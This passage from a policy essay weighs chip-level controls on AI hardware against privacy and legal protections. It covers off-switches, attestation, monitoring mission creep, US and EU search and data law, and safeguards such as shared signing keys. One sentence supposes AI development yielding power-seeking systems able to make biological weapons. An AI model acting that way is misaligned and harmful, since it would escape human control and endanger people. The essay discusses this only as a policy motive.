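NVIDIA's contrast between hardware and optional software is also less convincing now that foreign neoclouds have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool can't stop a GPU, but NVIDIA can already exert a milder form of control by revoking the certificate behind a chip's key. The chip would keep computing but fail attestation, so its owner would lose any customer who requires attestation.

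Petrie argues that governments may need an off-switch for chips if the risks from AI change quickly. For example, a leading laboratory might discover that an ordinary way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that could make biological weapons. Governments might then need to stop chips that thieves or smugglers had hidden. An "off" command can't reliably reach a shielded chip with no internet connection, so Petrie's chips stop unless they keep receiving permission to run.

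Under this arrangement, whoever grants permission could shut down a hospital's or a foreign government's chips by withholding a signature. Petrie leaves who should decide outside the paper's scope, but mentions national regulators and countries in an international agreement as options. If an accident or sabotage destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

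An off-switch might be worth these risks in a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe. The case for one looks weak if the only aim is to stop smuggling, because pings and audits can find many diverted chips without giving anyone the power to shut off lawful ones.

### How monitoring could spread to new purposes

Records collected for one purpose often become useful to someone else. Google's Location History let users see where they had been. Police realised that it could also show who was near a crime, so they didn't have to build their own tracking system. Google received its first warrant for data on everyone in a given area in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Similarly, tax collectors used aircraft broadcasts that the FAA had required for safety.

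A tax authority might likewise use a register of AI chips to find valuable equipment, and a copyright owner might ask a court for utilisation records to show when a company trained a model. Export Compliance Daily reports that some policy experts also fear location checks would lead to more intrusive controls on the chips.

Congress would have to approve some of these uses, and proposals can narrow, as when the June 2026 amendment dropped the Chip Security Act's study of workload checks. Still, each new use would cost less once the firmware, landmark servers and list of owners existed.

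Governments can also investigate without monitoring every chip. US authorities have secretly put trackers in selected shipments they considered likely to go to China, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. This is more secretive than a ping but affects far fewer people.

### What an authoritarian government could do with it

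An authoritarian government could use chip monitoring to find independent newspapers that run their own AI models, or it could make every chip's licence depend on using approved software. A list of models approved for safety could gradually come to exclude models for political reasons.

Such a government can already send police to a data centre or cut off its electricity, so monitoring would add little to its power over large, visible sites. Monitoring would add more to its power over small owners, because officials could check thousands of them remotely and notice when one changed its software. A system that classifies workloads could be very useful to a censor, though one that can only confirm that a chip is in Malaysia is of little use.

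For many countries, the more immediate worry may be control by a foreign government. If the US government could stop chips from working in Southeast Asia, it could use that power in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying F-35 fighter jets, partly over concerns that the US could control the jets through their software.

### What US search law protects

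The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose this protection for records they voluntarily give to a company, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that doctrine to a week or more of location records from a suspect's phone company.

In June 2026, *Chatrie* extended this to two hours of location data that Google held. The police had used a warrant to find people near a bank robbery. Six justices agreed that obtaining the data was a search, and five of them joined the main opinion, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

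It is therefore settled that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location from a technology company, which normally means that they need a warrant. Applying this to AI chips is extrapolation, and the answer probably depends on the data:

| Data | Closest precedent | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a chip in a data centre | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, but only loosely, because a server does not follow a person into homes and clinics | Weak |
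| A cloud customer's name and payments | Older cases on bank and telephone records | Weak to moderate |
| Prompts and answers | *Chatrie*'s comparison with emails and documents that users regard as their own | Probably strong |

The middle row is the least certain. In 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, according to Fallon, a lawyer who writes about data privacy. That ruling came before *Chatrie*, which casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, according to NC Criminal Law.

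A cloud company can also object on its own behalf. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest records to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A similar rule for customer records at data centres might fail for the same reason. But the Court allows broader inspections of a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining, and the government could argue that AI data centres are another such industry.

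Reason argues that US authorities need a warrant or the company's consent to track chip shipments, based on *United States v. Jones* (2012). That goes further than the ruling, which held that attaching a GPS device to a suspect's car and monitoring it was a search, but didn't decide whether the police always needed a warrant. Officials also have wider powers over goods that cross the border.

Foreign owners have the least protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the home in Mexico of a foreign citizen who had no significant voluntary connection with the United States. It probably would not protect a Malaysian company whose A100s are in Malaysia either. The amendment also restrains only the government, so NVIDIA can collect whatever privacy laws and its contracts allow.

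### Protection for code and computing

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, but US export rules required a licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before those judges ruled, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than many people assume. However, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

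The right to publish code doesn't establish a right to run it on an unmonitored chip. Courts have let governments regulate what code does, and checking a chip's location hardly affects anyone's expression. A licensing rule would be much easier to challenge on free-speech grounds if it let a regulator refuse a licence because it disliked a model's political answers.

NVIDIA might also argue that forcing it to write and sign monitoring firmware would violate its right to free speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock an iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the question remains open.

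Some states have tried to protect computing more directly. Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict the lawful private use or ownership of computing resources and infringe rights to property or free expression. These restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The act defines computing resources broadly enough to include an A100 and its firmware.

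But the act binds only state and local government and does not override federal law, so it wouldn't stop the Chip Security Act, NVIDIA's own rules or a treaty that the federal government put into effect. A location check that left the chip running might not count as a restriction. An earlier version of the bill required shutdown capabilities for AI-controlled infrastructure, but the final act instead requires a written risk-management policy.

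Similar bills have made less progress. Ohio's would apply much the same test to state agencies and local government, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* shows that it left a House committee in June 2026. A New Hampshire bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*, which criticises such bills, lists five such bills in four states and says most follow a model from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council.

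### European privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could limit private companies more than American constitutional law does. It covers information about any identifiable living person. The serial number of a chip in a large data centre would usually fall outside it, but a serial number that pointed to one researcher's workstation could be personal data. The EU's highest court held in *Breyer* (2016) that even a changing IP address can be personal data if a website operator has legal means of identifying the user. The IP addresses that NVIDIA's attestation service receives may sometimes qualify.

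When the GDPR applies, a company needs a legal basis for collecting the data and must limit how much it collects, how long it keeps it and what it uses it for. A company that collected location data to prevent smuggling therefore could not freely reuse it for marketing. An American law alone would not provide a legal basis, because the GDPR recognises only legal duties under EU or member-state law. The company could instead claim a legitimate interest in preventing smuggling, but it would have to weigh that interest against people's rights.

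The GDPR's treatment of technical evidence is less clear. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that whether coded data count as personal can depend on whether the holder can realistically identify the person. By extension, a fingerprint of a prompt might be personal data for the operator, which has the original, but not for a verifier who cannot link it to anyone.

The GDPR doesn't apply to a member state's own national-security work, which could include verifying a treaty, but human-rights law would still apply. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights required independent approval and continuing supervision for bulk interception of communications. Taps that record fingerprints of every prompt and let auditors examine a sample could raise similar questions, although no court appears to have considered such a system.

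### Which safeguards could work

**Holding less data.** Leaving data with companies keeps officials from browsing it, but companies can still receive legal demands for it or share it voluntarily. Storing it on users' devices gives stronger protection. Google moved Location History from its servers to users' devices in July 2025, and says it can no longer answer warrants for the location of everyone in an area. Chip owners could likewise keep the detailed timing records and send the regulator only a signed result, such as whether the chip was within the permitted region. The regulator could ask for the details if a check failed.

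**Warrants at each step.** In *Chatrie*, Google first gave the police data without names. The police then narrowed the list, and Google identified three people. Justice Jackson objected that no judge supervised the later steps. To avoid this, investigators of a suspicious workload could be required to get a judge's approval before learning the customer's name, and again before reading any content. A detector's alarm shouldn't be enough by itself to get that approval. If only 2% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of a 95% accurate detector, an alarm would give a judge little reason to think that a particular customer had broken the law.

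**Open-source agents.** Owners can read Fleet Intelligence's public code to see what data the agent sends to NVIDIA. The code doesn't show what NVIDIA does with that data, and the GPU's firmware isn't public. Owners also need a way to confirm that the program they install matches the published code, and to review updates before accepting them.

Exempting older chips and small owners from workload monitoring and forced replacement would protect universities' work and the equipment they bought lawfully. Exempt owners would still have to report sales to keep smugglers from exploiting the exemption, so the regulator would know who these owners were.

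An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, though they may simply renew it. Congress first set the business-records power in section 215 of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then extended it repeatedly until it lapsed in 2020. Records collected under the law should have their own deletion dates, because they would otherwise remain after the law expires.

An off-switch makes it harder to let the controls expire. If the licensing body closed, chips built to Petrie's main design would soon stop working. One last licence would only keep them running until they next lost power, when their allowance would return to zero. The body could instead publish its signing key, which would let owners issue their own licences.

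**Appeals.** A chip might fail a check because of a network fault, so its owner needs a quick way to show where it is. The US Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so unless the Chip Security Act provides otherwise, an owner might be able to appeal only to the Commerce Department. A neocloud that NVIDIA penalised would have only its contract and ordinary commercial law to rely on. Any system with licences should keep renewing them during an appeal, except in a defined emergency, because a licence that lasts a few days would expire long before a decision.

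**Shared control.** Several parties could hold separate signing keys, so that no single one could authorise chips alone. If k of n parties must sign each licence, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing. The choice of k therefore determines who has a veto:

| Signatures needed | Who can keep the chips running | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One of two rival states | Either state alone | Only both together |
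| Both rival states | Only both together | Either state alone |
| Two of three, including a neutral body | Any two | Any two |
| Three of five | Any three | Any three |

If a signature from one of the rival states were enough to authorise the use of chips, each state could approve its own secret project, but requiring both signatures would let either state shut down the other's hospitals and companies by refusing to sign. Adding a neutral body as a third signatory avoids both problems, but that body would decide every case on which the rivals disagreed, so they would have to trust it a great deal.

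Other parties would have real control over chips already in service only if NVIDIA needed their approval to sign firmware, and the H100 was not built to require that. Sharing the licence keys alone would not be enough, because NVIDIA could still sign firmware that bypassed them, and the US government might be able to order it to.
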